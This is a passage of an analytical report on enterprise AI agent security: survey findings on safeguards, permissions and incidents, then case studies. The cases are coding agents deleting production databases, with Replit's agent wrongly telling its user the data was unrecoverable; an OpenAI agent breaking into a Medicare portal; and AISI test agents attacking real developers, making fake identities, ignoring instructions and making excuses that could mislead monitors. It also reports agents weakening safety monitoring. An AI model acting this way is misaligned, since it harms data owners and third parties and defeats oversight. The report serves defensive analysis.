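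The incident rate alone is weak evidence of whether organisations are wrong to be satisfied with vendor safeguards. Near misses were twice as common as confirmed incidents. In a near miss, the vendor's classifier may have prevented the harm, but so may luck or a colleague who happened to look at the log. A buyer whose tool blocked a bad transfer has good reason to be satisfied with it, yet still counts towards the 54%.

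Respondents also seem less sure of their defences than of their tools. While 35% thought they were ahead of attackers, 32% thought the two sides were about even, 21% thought attackers were ahead and 21% said it was too early to tell. These answers add up to 109%, so some people evidently chose more than one. The doubts are compatible with satisfaction, since someone can think a security tool is good value and still worry about attacks.

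### Higher ratings after an incident

In a later wave, published in August, organisations that had been through an incident rated their tools higher than those that hadn't, according to a published summary of VentureBeat's *Four of five enterprises that secured AI agent identities still can't contain*. The summary doesn't give the scores or the number of organisations in each group, so it is unclear how large the difference was or whether it was due to chance.

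VentureBeat's explanation is that companies come to trust a tool that has saved them from a breach. That makes sense for near misses, which made up two-thirds of the events in June, but less sense for confirmed incidents, in which the tool had either failed or acted too late.

The cause could also run the other way, because better tools detect more trouble. A company with good monitoring may report three near misses where one with poor monitoring reports none. Early in the year, VentureBeat ran smaller surveys with 40 to 70 respondents on each topic. In VentureBeat's *The AI governance mirage*, 56% of respondents were "very confident" that they would detect a misbehaving model, yet nearly a third had no systematic way to do so before users or auditors found the problem. Companies like these could easily report no incidents because they had missed them.

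Some companies may also have been rating a new product rather than the one they had when the incident happened. In June, organisations that had had an incident were three times as likely as others to plan a purchase within 90 days, so some may have bought a replacement by the next wave. To separate these explanations, VentureBeat would have to survey the same companies before and after an incident and report near misses separately.

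I have little basis for a guess here, but detection deserves more attention than the "trust premium" in VentureBeat's account, because it affects how to interpret the incident rate. If good monitoring leads companies to report more incidents, a company that reports none isn't necessarily safer.

The same summary reports that organisations which isolate their highest-risk agents are less satisfied with their tools. This supports the idea that convenience drives the ratings, since sandboxes are among the less convenient controls. But these organisations may also know more about what can go wrong and judge every product more strictly. Company size is unlikely to explain the difference, because in June smaller organisations were both more satisfied and more likely to use sandboxes, which would make the isolating group more satisfied.

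### Changes between waves

The security surveys are hard to compare with one another because VentureBeat recruits new volunteers for each and has changed some questions. The earliest surveys were also very small. VentureBeat reported that monitoring took 24% of security budgets in February, when there were 50 respondents, and 45% in March, when there were 20. With so few respondents in March, a handful of unusual companies could have produced much of that rise.

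In April and May, 110 respondents answered a question about which tools they used. OpenAI's controls were the most common at 26%, followed by those from Azure (15%), AWS (14%) and Google (12%). No specialist vendor exceeded 3%. There was no satisfaction score for those months to compare with June's.

The share for OpenAI's controls then appears to double, from 26% to 51%. The difference is too big to be sampling error, but the wording of the question had changed, and the June version counted every product an organisation had in place. The increase therefore doesn't show that thousands of companies adopted OpenAI's guardrails within weeks. In both waves, model providers and cloud hosts were far ahead of specialists.

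The summary just mentioned and another of VentureBeat's *Agentic security* both cover the wave published in August. The table shows their figures next to June's.

| | June | Wave published in August |
|---|---|---|
| Incident or near miss | 54% | 53% |
| Rely mainly on providers and cloud hosts | 82% | 92% |
| Enforce limited permissions while agents run | 49% | 65% |
| Isolate highest-risk agents | 30% | 18% |
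| Give each agent its own identity | 32% | 49% |
| Share credentials somewhere | 69% | Nearly two-thirds |
| Defences ahead, compared with attackers ahead | 35% and 21% | Equal shares |

If these changes are real, companies got better at permissions and identities, relied more on their providers and became less confident. Only 8% both enforced permissions and isolated their riskiest agents. The fall in isolation, from 30% to 18%, is the hardest change to believe. Companies rarely dismantle working sandboxes, so the fall more likely comes from a different set of volunteers than from a change in practice. If the survey had about as many respondents as in June, the fall would also be barely larger than chance would produce.

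The incident rate hardly changed, which makes the June figure slightly more credible, although the two samples were recruited in the same way and could share the same bias.

### Falling trust in automated checks

A separate VentureBeat survey covered evaluations, the tests that score an agent's work before it goes live. Suppose a coding agent rewrites part of the shop's refund page and the new code passes an automated evaluation. The shop can then release the code immediately or have a programmer read it first.

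In July, 75% of organisations that deploy autonomous agents either allowed some production changes on automated results alone or were building systems to allow them within a year. By August this had fallen to 56% (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). In August, 32% already allowed this for particular low-risk agents or changes, and another 24% were working towards it. The share expecting to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

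Respondents with the final say on AI purchases made up 53% of the August sample, compared with 44% in July. This change can't explain the fall, because these decision-makers were more permissive than the rest in July, so having more of them should have raised the August figure. Among decision-makers alone, the share allowing or planning unreviewed changes dropped from 88% in July to 61% in August.

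About 118 of the 140 August respondents came from organisations that deploy autonomous agents. If July's group was a similar size, the 19-point fall has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. It is less certain that the fall marks a lasting trend. The corresponding figure in June was about two-thirds. If VentureBeat calculated it on the same basis, the fall from June to August is only 11 points, which is within the margin of error, and July's figure may have been unusually high.

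Plumb doesn't identify a cause, but bad experiences are one possibility. In August, 61% of organisations that test before deployment said that, within the past year, an agent or other AI feature had passed its tests and then caused a failure that customers noticed. The figure was half in June, when only 5% of respondents fully trusted their evaluations. The essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, calling for slower development of the most advanced AI wasn't responsible, because it appeared in September, after the survey.

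Meanwhile, the use of OpenAI's own evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59%. Such a large change in one month is probably due in part to differences in who answered, but an organisation can use a tool more while trusting it less to make the final decision. The shop might run every automated test it can find and still have a programmer read changes to the refund code. This is the same pattern as in the security survey, where buyers liked their tools and planned to add more.

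Spending plans changed much less than attitudes. In August, 30% of respondents chose human review as the kind of reliability investment that would grow most over the next year, compared with 31% in July. The share choosing safety and policy evaluation, which tests whether an agent refuses when it should, fell from 16% to 11%.

### Other surveys of buyers' opinions

The nearest comparison to VentureBeat's satisfaction score is a survey of 3,600 decision-makers described in *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026). In that survey, 87% saw room for improvement in how their organisations approve and control AI. The two results may be compatible, although they seem to conflict, because someone who rates a product four out of five also thinks it could be better. The question also covers an organisation's own procedures, so a manager can be pleased with the software but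 unhappy about who approves its use.

Security professionals gave different answers from VentureBeat's respondents about which tools companies rely on. *My Favorite Findings From the AI Security Decisions Report* (Zeltser, 2026) describes a survey in which Zeltser and his co-author Sounil Yu asked more than 300 of them how they secure AI. The most common answer was the general-purpose security tools they already had. Features from AI and cloud providers came second, ahead of controls built in-house and specialist AI products. Zeltser and Yu asked about AI in general, while VentureBeat asked about agents, which may partly explain the difference. Security teams are also more likely than AI buyers to think of the company's existing firewalls and access controls.

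Confidence also varies widely between surveys. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports that 57% of respondents had moderate or high confidence that their agents' access was appropriately limited. TechFinitive's *Enterprises left exposed by AI agent access, study finds* reports a corresponding figure of 94% from a survey for the security company Cequence, though only 33% of those organisations gave agents least-privilege access.

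## What organisations report about permissions, checks and costs

Companies have also told researchers which controls they use, how much access their agents have and what has gone wrong. Nobody checked these accounts against the companies' systems. They are still useful alongside the satisfaction scores, because asking how an agent gets its permissions gets a more definite answer than asking whether its owner is happy.

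### Where companies get their controls

The security professionals in Zeltser and Yu's *AI Security Decisions Report* relied most on general-purpose tools they already had, then on features from AI and cloud providers, then on controls built in-house, and least on AI-specific products. This order surprised Zeltser, given how many products now exist to defend AI.

In VentureBeat's June survey, by contrast, 82% relied mainly on a provider's or cloud host's product. The results differ partly because Zeltser and Yu asked about every kind of AI asset, not only agents. The most common was AI-written code, which a company can scan with the tools it uses for other code. Zeltser and Yu also asked specifically whether controls came from existing tools, according to a press release reposted by eNewsPF.

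The same control can also fall into different categories. Suppose the shop extends its staff's Microsoft login system to the support agent. Its security manager might call this an existing tool, but VentureBeat would probably count it as a cloud host's product.

*AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) describes an autumn survey that asked 1,100 IT and security decision-makers for their two main AI controls. Guardrails built into the AI ranked near the top, along with outside containment and human oversight. Explicitly defining what an agent may do came last, chosen by a quarter, although most respondents agreed that limiting access matters more than predicting every threat. An executive at the security company Illumio blames friction, saying that companies plan to restrict a new agent once they understand it better but rarely get to that point.

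Existing tools may not cover agents well. In Zeltser and Yu's survey, dedicated controls were least common for the software that connects a model to its tools, the data flowing through an agent and the agent's identity. Respondents worried most about the data and the identity. One in eight said their organisation hadn't decided who was accountable for AI security. This group was small, but it was about twice as likely to have no dedicated controls as organisations where the security chief was accountable.

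### How much access agents have

Enterprise Management Associates (EMA), a research firm, surveyed 202 IT and security leaders for Cequence Security, which sells protection for applications and agents. All the respondents worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees that were deploying or evaluating agents, according to the company's *New Cequence & EMA Research*.

As mentioned earlier, 94% of respondents to this survey were confident about their agents' access, while 33% granted least privilege. SecureWorld's *Enterprises Say Their AI Agents Are Secure; the Data Say Otherwise* (2026) reports that the 94% consists of 48.5% who were very confident and 45.5% who were somewhat confident. The largest group without least privilege, 38.1% of all respondents, gave agents broad standing access and reviewed it periodically. Another 7.9% rarely or never reviewed such access, nearly 11% gave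 agents all the permissions of whoever deployed them, and almost 9% had no consistent process.

At least 61% of respondents must have been confident without granting least privilege, even if everyone who granted it was confident. Some of them may have trusted their reviews to remove unnecessary access. If the shop gives its agent a token for the whole payment account and reviews that access every three months, a manager could honestly believe the access is under control, even though a planted instruction could make the agent use all of it before the next review.

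Surveys disagree widely about credential sharing. Only 3% of EMA's respondents said that agents shared or inherited credentials from people or service accounts, compared with 69% in VentureBeat's June survey. Differences between the questions explain much of the gap. VentureBeat counted sharing anywhere in the organisation. In EMA's survey, 32.2% chose a separate answer, that they required separate identities but didn't enforce this consistently, which would include companies where some credentials were still shared.

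Postman, which makes software for working with APIs, surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives in autumn. About four in ten hadn't worked out how credentials and identity should work for agents, according to *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running* (Pogorelec, 2026). Three in ten let agents use the same credentials as any other program, and about a third gave each agent its own identity.

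Companies that design their APIs before the software around them were better at keeping lists of agents and naming owners. They were also more likely to give each agent its own identity, yet 43.2% let agents share ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that don't design APIs first at all. Pogorelec links this sharing to the larger number of agents they run, though Postman's researchers caution that the survey shows correlation, not cause. The explanation is plausible because a company can set up its refund agent carefully and still run an experiment with a borrowed key.

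Many organisations have also not completed a review of existing permissions. *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* (Poireault, 2026) reports a study by the software company Syskit in which 43% of organisations with agents in Microsoft 365 had completed one. The review matters because an agent can use access that someone granted by mistake in the past. If someone at the shop once shared the payroll folder with all staff, perhaps nobody noticed, but an agent searching for an order number might open it.

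### Whether anything checks an action before it happens

In EMA's survey, 34.2% of respondents checked whether an agent was authorised when it attempted a specific action. According to TechInformed, another 38% relied on periodic policy reviews and 21% on standing permissions.

The 34.2% probably overstates how many organisations have independent enforcement that could stop a wrong refund, because the question covers when the check happens but not what it compares. The shop's payment system checks the agent's token every time, so a manager could truthfully choose this answer even if the token permits any refund to anyone.

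Cybersecurity Insiders' *AI Risk and Readiness Report* (2026), produced with support from the security company Netskope, reports how 1,253 security and IT professionals said their organisations mainly enforced AI security policies. The most common method was relying on written rules and employees' compliance (31%), followed by real-time blocking at a gateway or proxy (23%), scanning for violations afterwards (20%) and controls on the device (15%). The other 11% had no policies or did not enforce them. The question covered AI policies in general, so the 23% includes companies that only stop employees from uploading files to a chatbot.

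A separate question asked whether the organisation could prevent a risky action, such as an agent deleting a code repository. Only 9% said yes. The report's summary says that the other 91% discover what an agent did only after it has acted, but their answers were more varied:

- 24% could prevent some actions but not all.
- 35% would find the action only in the logs afterwards.
- 32% had no visibility into agents' actions, so they might never find out.

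A third of respondents could therefore block at least some actions, which is close to EMA's 34.2%. Some of the others may have had little to block, because only 33% of organisations ran approved agents in production, while 34% limited them to experiments and 10% prohibited them. But another 23% reported unapproved use, where a missing check is more worrying.

Organisations are often slow to detect and contain out-of-scope actions. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports that 32.2% of EMA's respondents could do both automatically within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. An agent that issues a €190 refund every minute could pay out €11,400 in an hour unless a daily limit stopped it. In the autumn survey that Zorz describes, 84% said they could see how AI systems access data, but only 49% could see and audit every action an agent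 takes.

### Why reported incident rates range from 37% to 88%

EMA found that 65% of organisations had seen an agent act outside its intended scope or authorised access. Other surveys give quite different rates. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), based on a survey for the agent security company Zenity, reports that agents had exceeded their permissions at 53% of organisations and that 47% had an agent-related security incident within a year. *The State of AI 2026* (2026), by AvePoint, which sells data governance software, reports that 88.4% had at least one breach due to agents. *Production is where the real story starts* (2026), by Sinch, which sells communications infrastructure, reports that 74% had withdrawn a customer-facing agent after what the company calls a governance failure.

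The table compares the main figures. Quotation marks show a survey's own wording, and the other questions are paraphrases.

| Survey and sample | Sponsor | Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMA, 202 IT and security leaders | Cequence | Published August 2026 | How confident are you that agents have no more access than they need? | 94% very or somewhat |
| EMA, same sample | Cequence | Same | How do agents get their access? | 33% by least privilege |
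| EMA, same sample | Cequence | Same | When do you evaluate an agent's authorisation? | 34.2% at the moment of action |
| EMA, same sample | Cequence | Same | Has an agent acted outside its intended scope or authorised access? | 65% yes, including near misses |
| Cloud Security Alliance, 445 IT and security professionals | Zenity | September and November 2025 | Have agents exceeded their intended permissions? | 53% yes |
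| Cloud Security Alliance, same sample | Zenity | Same | Have you had a security incident involving an agent in the past year? | 47% yes |
| Cybersecurity Insiders, 1,253 security and IT professionals | Netskope | Early 2026 | "How are your AI security policies primarily enforced?" | 23% inline |
| Cybersecurity Insiders, same sample | Netskope | Same | Can you prevent a risky AI-driven action before it happens? | 9% yes, 24% partially |
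| Cybersecurity Insiders, same sample | Netskope | Same | "In the past year, has an AI tool caused an operational issue?" | 37% yes |
| AvePoint, 750 people responsible for data or AI | AvePoint | 2026 | Which of seven kinds of agent-related breach have you had in the past year? | 88.4% at least one |
| Sinch, 2,527 senior decision-makers | Sinch | January and February 2026 | Has an agent "ever been rolled back or shut down due to a governance failure"? | 74% yes |
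| Survey described by Zorz, 1,100 IT and security decision-makers | Not named; an Illumio executive comments | Published October 2026 | Have you had an AI-related security issue or warning sign in the past year? | Three in four |
| Postman survey described by Pogorelec, nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives | Postman | Published November 2026 | How do agents log in? | Three in ten use ordinary API credentials |

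AvePoint counts seven kinds of problem as breaches. They include shadow identities, such as unmanaged service accounts, and logs too poor to support an investigation, though most people wouldn't call a poor log a breach. A long list also makes a respondent more likely to report at least one breach. About half of AvePoint's respondents reported exposed data and about half reported manipulated agents. If these two problems were independent, about 75% of respondents would have had at least one of them, before counting the other five kinds.

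**Near misses.** Of EMA's 202 respondents, 29% reported measurable harm to the organisation and 36% reported a near miss, which together make up the 65%. SecureWorld wrongly presents the two figures as shares of that 65%. VentureBeat's 54% consists of 18% with confirmed incidents and 36% with near misses. In samples of this size, chance alone could explain the gap between 54% and 65%.

Rates are much lower when surveys count only serious harm. In the Cybersecurity Insiders survey, 37% of respondents said their AI tools had caused operational problems, but most of these described a minor nuisance, and only 8% of all respondents reported significant disruption. For a company deciding how much to spend on protection, 8% to 29% is a more useful range than 37% to 88%, although the surveys behind the lower range define harm differently and none reports how much money was lost.

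**Time and scale.** Sinch asked whether a withdrawal had ever happened, while several other surveys asked about the past year. A company with more agents also has more chances to answer yes. If each agent had a 5% chance of acting out of scope in a year, independently of the others, a company with five agents would have a 23% chance of at least one case, and a company with twenty would have a 64% chance. Nearly 40% of EMA's respondents ran more than twenty agents, so a large share of companies could report a case even if each agent were fairly reliable.

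Survey answers can differ by the respondent's role. In Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026), 77% of technical leaders reported withdrawals, compared with 69% of business leaders. Sinch also found that 60% of executives thought AI programmes were succeeding, compared with 43% of people on the teams delivering them. People who see an agent fail are likely to remember it better than directors who read monthly summaries.

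**Detection.** Among organisations that called their guardrails fully mature, 81% had withdrawn an agent, compared with an average of 74%. Sinch attributes this to better monitoring, which reveals failures that others miss. These organisations may also run more agents, or switch them off sooner. If the shop suspends its agent after one reply includes another customer's address, that counts as a withdrawal, even though it is what a careful owner should do.

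Cequence, Zenity, Netskope and AvePoint all sell remedies for the problems their surveys describe. A sponsor can influence a survey's questions and headlines even if nobody invents the answers. Zenity paid for the Cloud Security Alliance survey and helped to write the questionnaire, though the Alliance analysed the results. In the press release, Zenity's chief executive says that scope violations are "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently because only 8% answered that agents never exceed their permissions. But only 53% reported that agents had done so, and some of the remaining 39% may not have known.

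### What controls cost in staff time

Sinch's *The real cost of governance failures* (2026) reports that 84% of AI engineering teams spend at least half their time on guardrails and safety controls. Sinch asked how teams divide their time between this work and improving what the agent can do. An even split was reported by 49%, while 35% said they spent most of the time on guardrails. Another 14% said they spent most of it improving the agent, and 2% weren't sure.

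The question gives rate limiting, masking personal data and retry logic as examples of guardrails. Rate limiting caps how many requests a system accepts in a given period, and retry logic resends failed requests. Retry logic mainly makes a service more reliable, and a careless version could issue the same refund twice. None of the three checks a refund against the original order. The 84% therefore measures a broad category of engineering work, not the cost of independent enforcement.

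The answers are also rough. A team that spent 40% of its time on guardrails would probably have chosen "even split", and the question leaves out meetings, maintenance and other work. According to Sinch's *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), all the respondents were directors, vice-presidents or top executives, and many of them were therefore estimating other people's time. They all worked at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, and their answers covered only customer communications.

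Sinch, which sells communications platforms, argues that much of this work belongs in the platform. The argument is reasonable for tasks like masking card numbers, since every company needs to do this and it is wasteful for each to write its own code. But the platform's vendor can't know the shop's returns policy, so the shop would still have to write and maintain its refund rules.

Teams with agents in production spend more time on safety work than teams still preparing to launch. Sinch takes this to mean that safety work grows with each new agent and channel. It could also reflect problems that appear only when real customers start writing in. Either way, a company that budgets only for building its controls will probably run short. If the shop had two engineers working on its agent and they spent half their time on safety, that work would take the equivalent of one full-time job.

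### Delayed and withdrawn deployments

In EMA's survey, 67.8% of respondents said that a security or governance review had delayed or stopped an agent deployment. AvePoint found that 86% had delayed agents because of data security or data management risks, by an average of 5.92 months. For 29%, the delay was longer than six months.

Guardrails did not cause all of these delays. AvePoint's respondents often had poor data and old access problems that they would have had to fix anyway. A delay of several weeks may also be justified if the review stops an agent that holds a key to the whole payment account. None of these surveys estimates the losses that a delay prevented, so they can't show whether the reviews were worth it.

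Slow reviews can also weaken control. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) describes AWS interviews with 154 executives at 128 organisations. Some organisations still used review procedures designed for six-month IT projects, and some teams stopped asking for approval when a two-week experiment had to wait a month for it. AWS recommends setting security limits outside the agent. It has a commercial interest in this advice because it sells a gateway, but the advice is sound for the reasons already given. One bank, Bradesco, sorts projects by whether they use personal data, run live and need a person involved, then assigns controls to match, so low-risk projects don't have to wait behind dangerous ones.

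In the autumn survey of 3,600 decision-makers that Pogorelec describes, 87% said that AI projects needed faster authorisation to stay competitive, and 91% of that group also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control. Among companies that had deployed or expanded AI quickly, 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. Without a matching figure for slower companies, this doesn't show that speed was the cause.

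Withdrawing an agent returns its work to people and requires engineers to find the fault, repair it and test the agent again. When Sinch asked about the most significant effect of a technical failure in a customer conversation, 35% of respondents chose extra work for human support staff, 34% chose damage to reputation and trust, and 9% chose direct loss of revenue. If the shop's agent normally handles most complaints, switching it off in December could leave Maria with hundreds of e-mails.

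Abandoned projects can leave credentials behind. According to TechInformed, EMA asked what had happened to most pilots that didn't reach production, and 19% of respondents said they were paused indefinitely and 12% said they were discontinued. The combined 31% is therefore a share of respondents, though Cequence reports it as the share of agent pilots that have stopped. In Postman's survey, only 9% had a process for retiring an agent. If the shop drops its refund experiment but forgets to revoke the token, anyone who finds the token can still issue refunds.

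### The burden of approvals

None of these surveys measures approval fatigue directly, for example by comparing how carefully people check their first and hundredth requests of the day. The best evidence is still Anthropic's report that users accept more than nine in ten permission prompts, but it doesn't show how many of those prompts they should have refused.

Companies appear to be adding human approval in some places and removing it in others. Among AvePoint's respondents, adding human checks was the most common response to security concerns about agents. But in the survey Zorz describes, 70% of decision-makers now let AI take decisions or actions that would have needed a person's approval a year earlier. A company could do both, for example by dropping approval for small refunds and adding it for changes to bank details.

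The time Maria spends on reviews depends heavily on which refunds the shop requires her to check. Suppose the agent proposes 200 refunds a day and a careful check takes 30 seconds. Reviewing them all would take 100 minutes, and she would probably be skimming well before the end. If fixed rules handled nine in ten, she could review the remaining 20 in ten minutes and would have time to open the original e-mail when something looked odd.

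## What incident reports show about agents with live access

Surveys count incidents but rarely explain how they happened. Reports on individual cases give more of the details a buyer needs to judge a safeguard, such as the agent's task, its access and who intervened. Three of the best-known cases, at Replit, PocketOS and Meta, involved agents in ordinary use. Two others, from an OpenAI research project and a UK government test, involved agents running without some of the usual safeguards, so they are weaker evidence about the products companies buy.

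### Coding agents that deleted production databases

In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit, a software development platform, deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin of the software community SaaStr (SFist, 2025). Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to show him every proposed change before making it. His safeguard was text in the model's input, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the database.

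The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself, according to Fortune (2025). Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases from production ones automatically, improved its recovery system and built a planning-only mode for the agent. Separating the databases is a better remedy than a stricter instruction because it changes what the agent can access.

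Nine months later, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs reservations and payments for car rental businesses. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding product running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and it was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system for testing.

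An agent at PocketOS encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. According to a post on bubbles.town, the agent searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete production storage. Railway didn't ask for confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same volume, so one call erased the data and the backups.

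An AI coding agent deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds, too quickly for anyone to realistically stop it. The deletion caused a 30-hour outage, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. PocketOS used a three-month-old backup until Railway restored the lost data from off-site copies, as Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports.

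PocketOS's suppliers provided the safeguards. Anthropic had trained the model, Cursor supplied the agent, and Railway checked the token and accepted it because it was genuine. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blames Cursor and Railway. His complaint about Railway is fair, since a token for managing domains shouldn't be able to delete storage. But PocketOS had also left the token where the agent could read it.

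Some of the details come from the agent's own explanation, which Crane called a written confession. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advises readers to treat them with caution. A model asked to explain an action will produce a plausible account, but not a record of what caused it. Replit's agent, which wrote that it had "panicked", was wrong about whether Lemkin could recover his data. In the PocketOS case, the token's scope and the missing database are firmer evidence.

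### Bad advice at Meta

An agent can also expose data without accessing it. In March 2026, an engineer at Meta posted a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague asked an AI agent to analyse it. The agent posted an answer without permission, according to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*. An employee followed the advice, which gave engineers access to large amounts of data they weren't authorised to see.

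A Meta AI agent exposed data inside the company for about two hours, including sensitive information about users. Meta gave the incident its second-highest internal severity rating but said that none of the data left the company (Knowles, 2026, *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak*).

In this incident an employee, not the agent, changed who could see the data. Identity checks would probably have found nothing wrong with either of them, since the agent could post to the forum and the employee evidently had the power to change access to the data. The failure came between the agent's answer and its publication. Meta ran the agent, the forum and the data systems, so it could have required approval at any of them.

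### An OpenAI agent in an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, OpenAI researchers asked an internal agent to gather information from the internet about public spending on medicines (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). The agent, which was not deployed for a customer, had internet access but no account or password for the Medicare portal it later entered. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent also lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

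The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It used a vulnerability in the portal to read parts of internal program files and settings, and it created a small test file on the server.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records, taken credentials or deleted anything. However, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may also have been compromised.

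Nobody stopped the agent while it was working. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The company took another 29 days to e-mail Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff there noticed the message the following afternoon.

OpenAI therefore had a record of the breach for weeks before anyone read it. Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold told Coker that organisations should assume they can't see such behaviour in real time either, unless they have dedicated monitoring. Manifold has a commercial interest in that advice, but OpenAI's delay supports it.

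### The UK AI Security Institute's test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, gave agents a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. Its unusually complete *Incident Report* covers all 122 runs, which involved seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

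In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the exercise. It then used fake identities to press a maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

AISI had given the agents open internet access and turned off the model developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do. A sandbox separated the agents from AISI's own systems, and no agent tried to break out. But the sandbox didn't separate the runs from each other. One agent left public messages online, and later agents found them and reused its accounts.

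The unsanctioned actions took place between 25 and 28 July. AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on 28 July, and staff ended every run within an hour. The exercise itself had no live monitoring.

The models differed considerably:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0%, compatible with up to about 7% |

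These rates apply only to a difficult exercise with safeguards removed. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible within the rules, which may have encouraged the agents to look outside the exercise. But Mythos 5 sometimes went outside it even when it had everything it needed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that AISI no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests.

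One possible explanation was that Mythos 5 mistook the maintainer for part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by resuming the task from a summary of the agent's earlier work. They simulated the results of its tool calls, so nothing reached the internet. They also added to the summary up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise.

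With more of these statements, Mythos 5 more often said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 statements.

The researchers then added a section that told the agent not to attack, but it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%). With so few samples, the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. The instruction clearly helped, but an owner couldn't rely on it to prevent something that must never happen. It might have worked better in the original prompt, where owners usually put such limits.

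Järviniemi and colleagues found a similar gap between answers and actions in most of the other models they tested. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that newer Anthropic models began the attack far less often in replays. The AISI researchers found no attacks by Claude Opus 5.5. They think this may be partly because the model more often recognised that it might be in a test, so the result may not fully apply to ordinary work.

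In the replays, Mythos 5 often justified its attack by claiming, on poor evidence, that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that such claims can mislead a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning. They point to an earlier Anthropic incident in which the company's monitor would probably have accepted the model's excuse. A rule that checks a destination against an approved list isn't affected by such claims.

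Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks the common failure in the summer's testing incidents was a lack of monitoring. Better monitoring would have shortened AISI's incident, but an alert can still arrive after the first malicious message has gone out. In its later analysis, AISI (2026) sets a stricter standard by requiring test environments to prevent harm no matter how the models behave.

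### Which controls would probably have prevented the harm

Nobody has rerun these incidents with a different control in place. The answers in the table are inferences from the published accounts.

| Incident | Check at the tool call | Narrower credential | Isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, if it blocked deletions or held them for approval | Yes, if the agent could not write to production | Yes, if the agent could not reach the production database |
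| PocketOS | Only if it also covered commands the agent ran itself | Yes, if the token could manage only domains | Yes, if the sandbox excluded the file with the token |
| Meta | Partly, by holding the answer until someone approved it | No, because an employee made the change | No, unless the agent could not post to the forum |
| Medicare portal | Possibly, if it could tell ordinary requests from attempts to break in | No, because the agent had no credential for the portal | Yes, but the agent would have needed saved copies of its sources |
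| AISI test | Yes, if it allowed only approved destinations | No, because the agent created its own accounts | Yes, if the exercise had no route to the open internet |

A narrower credential would have prevented both database deletions, and restricting a credential doesn't require judging what the agent is trying to do. It wouldn't have helped in the other three cases, because the agents at AISI and OpenAI obtained access that nobody had given them, and Meta's agent acted through an employee. An organisation that carefully reviews its tokens still has to control where its agents can connect.

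SC Media's *AI coding agent deletes production database in seconds* reports that the PocketOS agent ran a command that called Railway directly. A gateway that handled only the agent's listed tools would have missed the call. A confirmation step at Railway would have caught it if the agent couldn't confirm its own request. Meta could have required a second person to approve any change that opens sensitive data to many employees. That rule would work whether the idea for the change came from an agent, a colleague or an old manual.

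The Medicare case is harder to prevent with a written rule. A researcher looking into medical spending has good reason to visit a government statistics portal, so a list of approved sites might well have included it. The check would have had to detect that a particular request was an attempt to do more than retrieve statistics. A model could make that judgment, but would sometimes get it wrong. Saved copies of the public data would have been safer, but would have limited the agent to sources somebody had already chosen.

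AISI can block most of the internet because its exercise doesn't require contact with strangers. It plans to allow only carefully controlled connections and to require a reason for any internet access. The shop can't restrict access as much because its support agent has to deal with strangers.

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring. That is a good reason to keep controls, and any credential that can change them, out of an agent's reach.

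### When attackers compromise the gateway

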